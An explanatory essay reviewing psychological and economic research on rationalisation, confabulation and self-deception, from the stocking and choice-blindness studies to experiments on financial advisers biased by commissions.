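People can apply biased standards of proof when they judge the evidence they find. *Rationalization as performative pretense* (D'Cruz, 2014) reviews research suggesting that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. In an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side thought the study supporting its view was better conducted. This need not be wishful thinking, because someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt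 a study that contradicts it.

Another experiment shows that an unwelcome claim can make people reason better. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan asked participants to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. People usually do badly at this because they look for cases that fit the rule and neglect the ones that could break it. Participants did much better when the rule implied that they would die young.

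A person who wants a conclusion may also stop looking once he has enough evidence for it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked students to test their saliva with a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez had told some students that this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. A student who feels well has some reason to be surprised by a bad result, so caution may explain part of the difference.

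These steps can also give someone a false belief about his own motives. The rationalising adviser wants to think that he chose fund A for his client's sake. He searches his memory, recalls noticing the low fees, asks whether they could have been his reason, and looks no further. He has repressed nothing, and he may never have believed that the commission motivated him.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

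People often go beyond explaining an action and change what they believe or want to match it. When experimenters ask people to choose between a toaster and a radio that they value about equally, people afterwards place a higher value on the one they chose. People also become more confident in a horse once they have bet on it. Although this looks like a mistake, because a bet does not make a horse run faster, Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that the habit of mind behind such changes is useful on the whole.

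Cushman argues that much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which often reflect facts we have never put into words. Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes instinctively recoils from one, then explains her reaction by deciding that snakes are dangerous. She had no such belief when she recoiled, so it wasn't her reason. But people have the instinct because many snakes are venomous, so her new belief is broadly true, and she can use it to plan a safer route. Cushman calls such an explanation a useful fiction.

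She could have decided instead that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain recoiling equally well. Cushman suggests that people avoid such conclusions through something close to Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities. If *a* is the act and *b* is a possible belief, the rule is

P(b | a) ∝ P(a | b) × P(b)

The probability of the belief given the act is proportional to the probability that someone with that belief would act this way, P(a | b), multiplied by how plausible the belief was beforehand, P(b). People would recoil from a snake whether they believed that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows, but only the belief about biting is plausible beforehand.

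Cushman gives the example of women in Fiji who avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing because it is taboo. Most of it is toxic, though few of the women know exactly why they should avoid it. A mother who follows the taboo only because others do may come to think the seafood is dangerous, and so keep it from her baby as well. She will be right about most of it, although the taboo also covers some harmless species. But if she says she avoided it because of the danger, she is wrong about her motive. So even if Cushman is right, rationalisation can improve people's beliefs about the world without making their beliefs about themselves more accurate.

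How much rationalisation improves a reasoner's beliefs depends on what caused the behaviour. An adviser who recommends fund A for the commission and then decides it must be a good fund has learned nothing about its quality, because the commission reflects only what the fund's owners will pay to sell it.

Several commentators accept that rationalisation has a function but disagree about what it is. Altay and Mercier (2020) say the available data do not show that it helps people to reason or decide better. They think it protects people's reputations, and that it affects what people do later because others hold them to account. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that it sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate. For example, a mother who wrongly thought that one bite of the taboo seafood would kill her baby might be more careful to avoid it.

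Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2020), in *Cognitive dissonance processes serve an action-oriented adaptive function*, propose a motivational function. On their model, people who have made a difficult choice need to stop wavering in order to act on it, and coming to like what they chose helps. This explains the toaster better than Cushman's theory does. Cushman points out that automatic processes play some part in almost every choice, but it is hard to see what new information about a toaster a person could extract from them.

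Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues ask in what sense the reasons are fictional. One of them, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, had long argued that a person has a belief if attributing it to her is a good way to predict her behaviour. By that standard, a woman who reliably avoids snakes may already believe that they are dangerous. Her explanation would then be less fictional than Cushman thinks.

In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford doubts that the evidence is as strong as Cushman supposes. Keith Chen and Jane Risen had already identified a problem with experiments like the one with the toaster. If a woman rates a toaster and a radio equally but slightly prefers the toaster, she will probably choose it, and her next rating may reveal that preference even if choosing changed nothing. One experiment that Cushman cites avoids this problem. The researchers tricked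 people into thinking they had subliminally chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand. The participants came to like the destination they thought they had chosen, although they had made no choice that could have revealed an existing preference.

### Pretending to deliberate

Cushman writes about people who have already acted, but people also rationalise while deciding what to do. D'Cruz takes his main example from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to help his half-sisters, and he plans to give them £3,000. His wife Fanny protests that this would rob their son, so John halves the sum. He then considers paying the women's mother £100 a year instead, until Fanny objects that people with annuities live for ever. He settles on an occasional present of £50, and finally on only neighbourly help.

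The Dashwoods don't simply make up their reasons. Some are irrelevant, such as how cheaply the women will be able to live. Their son's interests are relevant, but the couple give them too much weight. Other reasons, such as the chance that money will be short one year, are hard to check. D'Cruz thinks John and Fanny are so intelligent that they must know these reasons don't establish their conclusion. But most philosophers agree that a person cannot consciously form a belief on grounds she considers irrelevant to its truth. For example, an offer of a million dollars would give someone a motive to believe the earth is flat, but it would not convince her. D'Cruz resolves the puzzle by extending Gendler's idea of self-deception as pretence. Rationalisers act as if they were weighing evidence, and then as if the conclusion were true.

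Rationalising does not feel like acting in a play, but D'Cruz replies to this objection that a method actor can pretend without attending to the fact that he is pretending. Unlike the actor, a rationaliser never decided to pretend. D'Cruz compares the rationaliser to a student who sits spellbound in a philosophy seminar and realises only years later, when she finds a subject she loves, that her interest in philosophy was a pose. He concedes that readers may interpret the student differently, and he doesn't mind if they call rationalisation "pretense-like" rather than pretence.

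In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, D'Cruz also distinguishes rationalisation from biased inquiry. He imagines Fred, whose paper a journal has rejected for reasons that the referees explained in detail. Fred tells himself that his work is too original for them, that they are lazy, or that they plan to steal his ideas. D'Cruz thinks that Fred isn't trying to find out whether his paper was good, because he settled on the answer before he started. On an account like Mele's, Fred would be trying to find out, but his wishes would distort the attempt. D'Cruz compares Fred to Frankfurt's bullshitter because he only needs a plausible story, although Fred is also his own audience. If this is right, then Fred, like Gendler's self-deceiver, isn't lying when he tells a colleague that the referees were wrong.

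D'Cruz's evidence that Fred knows his reasons are bad is that we feel contempt for Fred, that he would probably avoid discussing the paper with honest friends, and that people whose rationalisations collapse feel they knew the truth all along. This evidence isn't decisive, because we also blame people for carelessness, Fred may avoid his friends only because he fears what they would say, and people often think in hindsight that they knew something they didn't.

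D'Cruz expects rationalisers to drop the pretence when the stakes are high or someone questions them closely. But Kunda's theory predicts that people will reason more carefully when they have more reason to be accurate. So when Fred finally concedes that the paper was weak, D'Cruz would say he is admitting what he already knew, whereas on Kunda's theory he may be discovering it.

Both accounts could apply to Fred at different times. He might start by pretending the referees were fools and end up believing it. D'Cruz thinks pretending something can lead a person to believe it, and he worries that habitual rationalisers who lack honest friends will end up deluded. He also thinks a single train of thought can mix honest inquiry with rationalisation, as when a detective follows every lead except the ones that point to his son.

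## How well do people know their own motives?

A false account of one's reasons doesn't have to serve a purpose. An adviser who earns no commission might read the brochures for four equally good funds and recommend fund A only because he read about it last. When his client asks why, he says its fees are low. He believes that was his reason, so he isn't lying. He isn't deceiving himself either, because no desire or emotion led him to believe it. He didn't notice that the reading order had influenced him, and low fees seemed a likely reason.

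Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons or past without knowing it is false. The client can consider it as a third explanation, besides lying and self-deception. Jones thought that everyone feels a need to give a logical account of himself, so even this adviser may have a motive. But that need explains only why he gives a reason at all, not why he mentions the fees, since the returns would have met it just as well.

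### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When people explain why they did something, they judge which causes would be plausible, as they might when explaining a stranger's behaviour, although it feels to them like looking inward.

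Nisbett and Wilson found the most famous evidence for this by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers by changing how clothes smelled. In one of these studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

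In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson tried to influence students' answers without their noticing. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled how often students gave the answers they hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

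People also said they were influenced by things that had made no difference. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions described the baby's messy crib, and 86 per cent of the students who read that description said it had increased the scene's emotional impact. But students whose version left it out found the scene just as moving.

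Even when people correctly report what influenced them, they may be guessing. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. When questioned, slightly less than a third said his hint had helped. Before giving this hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one by twirling a weight on a cord. Everyone in that group credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

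Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their tasks so that people's self-esteem would not depend on the answer. Few people would be ashamed to learn that a word list had made them think of Tide, so self-deception probably doesn't explain their mistake. The stocking study is less clear, because Nisbett and Wilson admit that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. If so, some of them suspected the effect and hid it.

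### Would a stranger have given the same answer?

If people explain themselves by judging what is plausible, an outsider should explain them equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking students to read a woman's application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during her interview, had been in a car accident, and would meet the reader later. The students rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other students, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgement.

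The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about what had influenced the readers' ratings of her intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count and spilled coffee shouldn't. Both groups were mostly wrong about the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

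This standard is disputed. It fairly tests whether looking inward makes people more accurate, but two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If a man takes an umbrella because it is raining, a stranger could easily guess why, but the man might still know his reason without guessing. The correlations are also less reliable than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages and a single unusual detail could change it a great deal. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

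Effects like these are also hard for people to report. The effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between two groups, and no reader saw the application both with and without the spill. To answer correctly, a reader would have to know how much she would have liked the woman without the spill. She could remember every thought she had while reading and still get this wrong. The motivated reasoner who recommends fund A has the same difficulty, because he can't observe what he would have concluded without a commission.

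*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about the stockings experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. A shopper might say she chose the last pair because it felt smoothest. If its position made it seem smoother to her, and she chose it for that reason, her account leaves out the position but correctly reports how she decided. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that people may often have been right that something else mattered more. But this defence doesn't apply to the people in Maier's experiment who credited the wrong hint.

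### The chicken claw and the shovel

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. An experimenter can show a picture to only one hemisphere of such a patient's brain. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a teenage split-brain patient called P.S., and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which goes with snow. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. When the researchers flashed the command "walk" to the right hemisphere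 of a split-brain patient, he might get up and explain that he was going to fetch a drink.

Here the researchers knew what had caused the act and that the speaking hemisphere had not received that information. P.S. stated his explanation as plain fact. Gazzaniga inferred that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly makes sense of what a person does using whatever information it has. The case is good evidence that someone can sincerely invent a reason with nothing to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about healthy people, because their hemispheres share information and the interpreter may have few such gaps to fill.

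### Defending a choice one did not make

Healthy people sometimes explain choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent group had judged the two women in each pair equally attractive. The researcher then handed each person the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

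Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps immediately and about a quarter in all. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some cited features that only this face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so.

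In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favourite, and then sampled it again while explaining their choice, after the researchers had secretly switched the contents. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. A person choosing between two equally attractive faces may have hardly any reason for his choice, so he may make one up when asked, and he may easily forget which face he chose. But the results with jam and tea show that this can't fully explain why people give reasons for choices they didn't make.

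A man who is handed the photograph of a woman he rejected, and says he chose her for her earrings, can't be reporting his actual reason. This doesn't show that he also invents reasons when the photographs haven't been swapped. He may sometimes remember his reasons and at other times just describe the photograph in front of him. The experiment does show that a listener can't tell which he is doing from how detailed or confident his explanation is.

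Vogel used brain scans to study people giving reasons for choices they had not made, and found activity in regions that people also use to understand one another. This finding fits Nisbett and Wilson's idea that we explain our own behavior the way we explain a stranger's, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because activity in the same regions doesn't show that the mental process is the same.

### Comparing what people say with what they choose

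*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but added that no experimental programme was continuing its work. The best recent evidence suggests a different conclusion from Nisbett and Wilson's. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) studied choices in which people weigh several features against one another.

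Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which a table described by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best predicted the participants' choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

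Here x is how the option scores on a feature, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose a woman choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her, while one that scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.5, so she takes the larger home. From enough choices like this, a researcher can infer her weights without asking her.

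Only 40 per cent of participants used the full formula. The others used shortcuts, such as considering a single feature or treating every feature they cared about as equally important. Many earlier studies assumed that everyone used the full formula, so they may have made people look more mistaken about themselves than they were. Morris and colleagues instead fitted a model to each person that allowed for shortcuts.

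The average correlation between reported and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Without the participants who used only one feature, and so had an easy task, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly identified the full combination of shortcuts they had or hadn't used, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. When 147 decision scientists were asked to predict the results for homes, they expected an average correlation of only 0.44 for the weights, but their predictions about the method were almost exactly right.

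Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. They showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid the observer for working out that person's weights accurately. The people who had made the choices still reported their weights more accurately, although they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained more of the variation in the inferred weights than the observers' reports did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films.

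This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their reasons than a well-informed stranger. It doesn't prove that people learn their reasons by looking inward, because someone might already know from past experience that she hates small homes. But participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than those with less, and observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background did no better than other observers.

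The results do not address another part of Nisbett and Wilson's argument, that people can miss influences nobody has pointed out to them. The table listed every feature the researchers manipulated, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers, by contrast, would have had to discover the influence of the stockings' position on their own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of features that are not listed for them, and they suggest testing whether people can report the effects of subtle visual cues.

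Results from Cash (2021) suggest that accuracy can be much lower, even when the features are explicit. The weights people said they gave to features of schools correlated surprisingly weakly with the weights inferred from their choices.

### Which motives do people report well?

People seem to be most accurate about considerations that they deliberately compared and would expect to matter. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often identify such causes correctly, as when a man hit by a stranger in the street says why he dislikes the stranger. They also noted that stockbrokers have some idea of how they weigh a company's growth and earnings, though Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to the rules that stockbrokers learn in training. They thought that people know their own feelings, plans and focus of attention better than observers do, but doubted that people can observe how these produce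 a decision.

People are worse at recognizing influences that seem too trivial or strange to matter, such as the order in which they see things. They also miss the influence of other people. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but persistently denied that the others had affected them. Some may have had a motive for denying it, since it is an unflattering reason for not helping.

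Even so, people have some awareness of such influences. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including the tendency to let an overall impression of someone affect one's view of their particular qualities. They then asked participants whether and how each bias had affected them. These reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, which is well above chance but accounts for only about 9 to 20 per cent of the variation. Asking about a specific influence may also help people recognise one they would not have mentioned if asked only for their reasons.

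Recognising an influence doesn't always remove it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants followed sources they knew to be only 50 per cent reliable. They admitted these sources had influenced them, and correctly reported more influence when more of the sources favoured their choice.

People may misreport motives that matter to their self-image. In five experiments with 2,191 participants, Carlson (2023), in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes, including some that benefited others, with what they chose. The reports were strongly related to the choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the researchers changed how much participants cared about others, the reports changed accordingly. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much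 they wanted to help.

An adviser who has compared fees and returns can therefore probably tell his client roughly how much each one counted, but he probably won't notice that he favoured the last brochure he read. A commission is different, because he knows about it and everyone sees money as a plausible motive. If he leaves it out, ignorance is a less likely explanation than it would be for the brochure order. He may be hiding it from the client, or he may have persuaded himself that a good adviser like him would never be swayed by it. The distortion that Carlson found could have arisen either way, since people who want to seem generous to a researcher may also want to seem generous to themselves.

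## Can experiments tell a self-deceiver from a liar?

An adviser who is hiding the influence of his commission would give the same answer, if asked about it, as one who has deceived himself. Researchers have therefore tried to set up situations in which liars and self-deceivers should behave differently. Nearly all of these tests compare groups, so even a clear result shows only that some people in a group deceived themselves, not which ones.

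### When the adviser learns of his commission

The most direct test varies when an adviser learns what he will earn. Suppose he studies two funds, decides that fund B is better, and only then learns that he gets a commission on fund A. If he is willing to lie, he can still recommend fund A, since he only needs to know about the commission before he speaks. A self-deceiver would find this harder, because he wants to believe his advice is good and has already decided that fund B is better. If he had known about the commission while comparing the funds, he could have interpreted the evidence in fund A's favour without noticing. So if advisers give more bad advice when they learn about the commission early than when they learn about it late, plain lying does not easily explain the difference.

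In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client. Advisers who learned of their commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned of it afterwards. The researchers concluded that self-deception helps advisers favour themselves and still think of themselves as ethical.

Two members of the team, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), repeated the test in a game where good advice is easy to identify. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, they describe a version in which each product is an urn of five balls, and the client receives the value of one ball drawn at random. Product A has three balls worth $2 and two worth nothing. Product B is equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. The adviser sees one ball from product B, then recommends a product, and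 earns an extra 15 cents for recommending the one that carries the commission.

Before he sees the ball, both products are worth $1.20 on average. If the ball is worth nothing, the probability that product B is good falls to

P(good | $0) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

and its average value falls to $1.00. An adviser with a commission on product B must then either give up 15 cents or cost his client 20 cents on average.

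Of the 299 advisers, 213 faced a conflict like this. Among them, 79 per cent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that earned it, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw the ball first. When the ball and the commission favoured the same product, the order made almost no difference (89 and 86 per cent). In another version, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia showed the ball and the commission on one screen, and advisers behaved much as if they had seen the commission first. Advisers apparently gave better advice only when they judged the product before they knew what they stood to gain.

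The 62 per cent matters as much as the difference, because these advisers learned of the commission last and still recommended the product that earned it, against the evidence of the ball. Some of them may have liked product A, which 16 per cent of advisers recommended even when the ball and the commission both favoured B. But many were probably doing what a liar would do. Only the additional 17 percentage points can be attributed to the order of information.

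### Inattention and reluctant lying

The order made no difference when there was no conflict, but this doesn't show that a wish was at work, because simple inattention would produce the same result. People often pay most attention to the first thing they learn, so an adviser who has just seen his commission may barely notice the ball. If he misses it altogether, the two products look equally good to him, and he can take the commission with a clear conscience without deceiving himself. His mistake hurts the client only if the ball favored the other product.

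Saccardo and Serra-Garcia use a model in which inattention gives self-deception its cover. Let λ be the probability that an adviser registers the ball, φ the probability that the ball conflicts with his commission, and p the probability that he suppresses a conflicting ball he has registered. If he later has no ball in mind, the probability that it was a conflicting one is

r = (λpφ + (1 − λ)φ) / (λpφ + (1 − λ))

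Suppose φ is 0.5 and he suppresses every conflicting ball. If he usually registers what he sees (λ = 0.9), r is about 0.91, and the gap in his memory is a strong sign of bad news. If λ is only 0.5, r is about 0.67, and he can more easily suppose that he wasn't paying attention. In this model, seeing the commission first lowers λ, which makes suppression more believable to the person doing it.

A reluctant liar could also produce the timing effect. He knows his advice is slanted whether he learns of the commission before or after judging the product, but he feels worse about it if he first judged the product with an open mind. If he knows about the commission from the start, he never forms a definite opinion, so he has less to contradict. In that case he is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to someone with a false belief.

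Researchers writing for the London School of Economics describe a related result that ordinary lying explains less well. Advisers who had once received a bonus for recommending an option later advised a second client without any bonus, and 30 per cent of them still recommended it. Advisers who had never received the bonus almost never did. A liar has no reason to keep giving bad advice once the bonus is gone, except perhaps to avoid a sudden change that would show the researchers why he made his first recommendation. A self-deceiver might keep giving it to avoid admitting that reason to himself.

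### Paying to see the commission first

In a larger experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let almost 6,000 advisers choose whether to see the commission or the ball first. Every adviser would learn of the commission before making a recommendation, so a plain liar had nothing to gain by seeing it early. Yet when seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, 41 per cent paid, and when seeing the ball first cost 5 cents, 30 per cent paid. Many of those who chose to see the ball first said they wanted to limit bias.

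Some advisers may have paid out of curiosity or confusion. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cut the commission to one cent, 13 per cent still gave up 5 cents to see it first, more than they could earn from it. Even with a 15-cent commission, paying to see it first was a poor bargain financially. Among advisers who had asked to see the commission first, those who did were about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them, which added only about 1.5 cents to their expected earnings. If they understood this, they were paying for something other than money, perhaps an easier conscience.

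The comparison is possible because the computer followed each adviser's choice only three-quarters of the time. It bears on the dynamic paradox of planning to deceive oneself. One adviser explained that he wanted to see his commission early "so I could be less tempted by the randomized drawing of product B". He seems to have arranged his own bias, and people who made the same choice were still swayed when they got the order they wanted. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia take this as evidence that self-deception can work even when people intend it. But the advisers may have planned only to avoid dwelling on inconvenient facts, without planning to believe anything false. Holton would call this wilful ignorance.

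Saccardo and Serra-Garcia tested whether beliefs had changed by asking advisers how likely it was that product B was bad and paying them for an accurate answer. They then measured how strongly each group's beliefs responded to the ball, on a scale where 0 is no response and 1 is the response that probability theory requires. The table covers advisers who got the order they had chosen.

| What they saw first | Response to an unwelcome ball | Response to a welcome ball |
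|---|---|---|
| Commission | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Ball | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Both groups responded less to unwelcome balls, as one would expect if their wishes biased them. But seeing the commission first reduced the response to welcome balls at least as much as the response to unwelcome ones, which looks more like inattention. There is some evidence that advisers suppressed more bad news after seeing the commission first, but Saccardo and Serra-Garcia call it "suggestive, though weak".

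An older bargaining experiment gives clearer evidence that beliefs can change. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people play opposing sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. Everyone read the same case materials and privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. People who knew their side before reading made predictions that favoured it more, and 28 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their side afterwards. Failing to settle cost both sides money. A liar would exaggerate to his opponent, but he would have no reason to do so in a private prediction with a bonus for accuracy. However, someone who reads a file as the plaintiff may remember more of the plaintiff's points simply because he expects to use them.

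A new laboratory replication should help resolve some of the remaining doubts about the urn game. Lai, Wang and Yang registered it in April 2026 as *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* and plan to recruit at least 300 participants. They point out that in the 2023 study the commission was always on product B when B was bad and on A when B was good. Advisers who played once couldn't have known this. In the new version, the commission will be independent of quality, people will play many rounds with feedback, and clients will know how advisers reach their recommendations. The team calculates that the sample is large enough to detect the timing effect but too small for them to expect to replicate the findings about which order people choose.

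### Winning too many coin flips

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied what he called moral hypocrisy, wanting to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. People may want to appear moral to others or to themselves. In experiments that Batson and colleagues published in 1997 as *In a Very Different Voice*, participants had to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task gave chances to win a raffle prize, and the other was dull and gave none. In one experiment, the researchers mentioned that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance at the better task, for example by flipping a coin, and provided a coin. They then left each participant alone to decide.

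A fair coin should give the good task to about half of the people who flip it, so a large excess must come from cheating, even though nobody can prove that a particular person cheated. Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of those ten took the good task, which would happen by luck only about once in a hundred times. Those who flipped also rated their decision as more moral than did those who took the good task without flipping.

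The excess shows that some people cheated but not whether they knew it. Someone who sees tails might tell himself that he had meant tails to stand for him, or that the first flip was for practice. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues removed the first excuse by labelling the two sides of the coin, and most people who flipped it still took the good task. But when participants sat facing a mirror, half of those who flipped gave the good task to the stranger.

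Batson proposed that people usually avoid comparing what they do with their own standards, and that a mirror makes the comparison harder to avoid. If so, at least some of the cheats had not fully admitted to themselves what they were doing. But the mirror could have had the same effect on people who cheated knowingly, because it may make a liar feel more ashamed or more worried that somebody is watching.

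### Judging oneself while busy

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tried to find out what people think before they have time to excuse themselves. In *The Duality of Virtue* (2008), they let participants divide two tasks, one short and easy and the other long and tedious. Most took the easy one and then rated how fairly they had acted. Other participants watched a stranger make the same choice and rated how fair it was. People judged their own choice to be fairer than the stranger's.

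Some participants had to remember a string of digits while they answered, which took up the attention they would need to construct an excuse. If people's kinder judgement of themselves depends on excuses, it should disappear under these conditions, and it did. These participants judged themselves as harshly as they judged the stranger. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people readily sense that they have been unfair and have to work to explain it away.

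This finding counts against the view that self-deceivers never see the unwelcome truth, although it would fit a person who sees it for a moment and then reasons himself out of it. It doesn't distinguish that person from a liar, because inventing an excuse and saying it with a straight face also takes effort. Some lie-detection methods make suspects do a second task for this reason. A participant who knew all along that he had been selfish might have denied it to the researchers when he had attention to spare and blurted out the truth when he didn't.

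### Believing a score one did not earn

One way round this problem is to ask people for a prediction that can be checked. In *Temporal View of the Costs and Benefits of Self-Deception* (2011), Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely gave people a general-knowledge test. Some had the answers printed at the bottom of the page, and they scored higher. Everyone then looked over a second test without answers and predicted their score on it.

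Someone who knows he scored well on a test by looking at the answers should expect to do worse without them, while someone who has convinced himself that he knew the material should expect to do well again. When researchers asked people to predict their scores on a second test without answers, those who had seen the answers to the first test predicted higher scores than those who hadn't, but did no better. They still predicted too high a score when the researchers paid for accurate predictions, and they overpredicted by more when they were given a certificate for their first score.

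An inflated prediction is better evidence of sincere belief than a rating of one's own fairness, because a liar would lose money by making one. He might accept the loss, though, because a modest prediction after a suspiciously good first score would come close to a confession. Someone who had just accepted a certificate would have even more reason to avoid that. Part of the effect also has an innocent explanation. An answer often seems obvious once we have seen it, so a person may honestly think he would have got it right, even if he has no wish to feel clever. The certificate result suggests that this wish does play a part.

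In 2021, the journal that published this study retracted a different paper on dishonesty, co-written by Gino and Ariely, because one of its experiments contained fabricated data. Both have denied fabricating data. The retraction does not concern the test-score experiments, but it is a reason to give more weight to replications by other teams than to further results from the same team.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

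The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). A liar may give himself away because he is nervous, visibly tries not to seem nervous, or has to keep track of both the truth and his story. Someone who believes what he is saying has none of these problems. And if the truth comes out, people tend to forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Von Hippel and Trivers count biased searching and biased memory as self-deception, so their theory doesn't require the self-deceiver to keep a hidden belief in the truth.

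Critics objected that liars have little need to deceive themselves, since people are bad at spotting lies. In a 2006 review of many experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that in most of these experiments strangers watched liars who had little at stake, and couldn't question them. They argued that our ancestors mostly had to fool people who knew them well and could keep questioning them. The reply is fair, but the theory then depends on a kind of lie detection that is hard to study.

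The theory implies that people should deceive themselves more when they expect to have to persuade someone. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). After all the participants took a difficult test, half learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, all the participants privately estimated how well they had done compared with others, and were paid for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade someone gave higher estimates. The people they would meet never saw the estimates, so a liar would have lost money by exaggerating and gained nothing.

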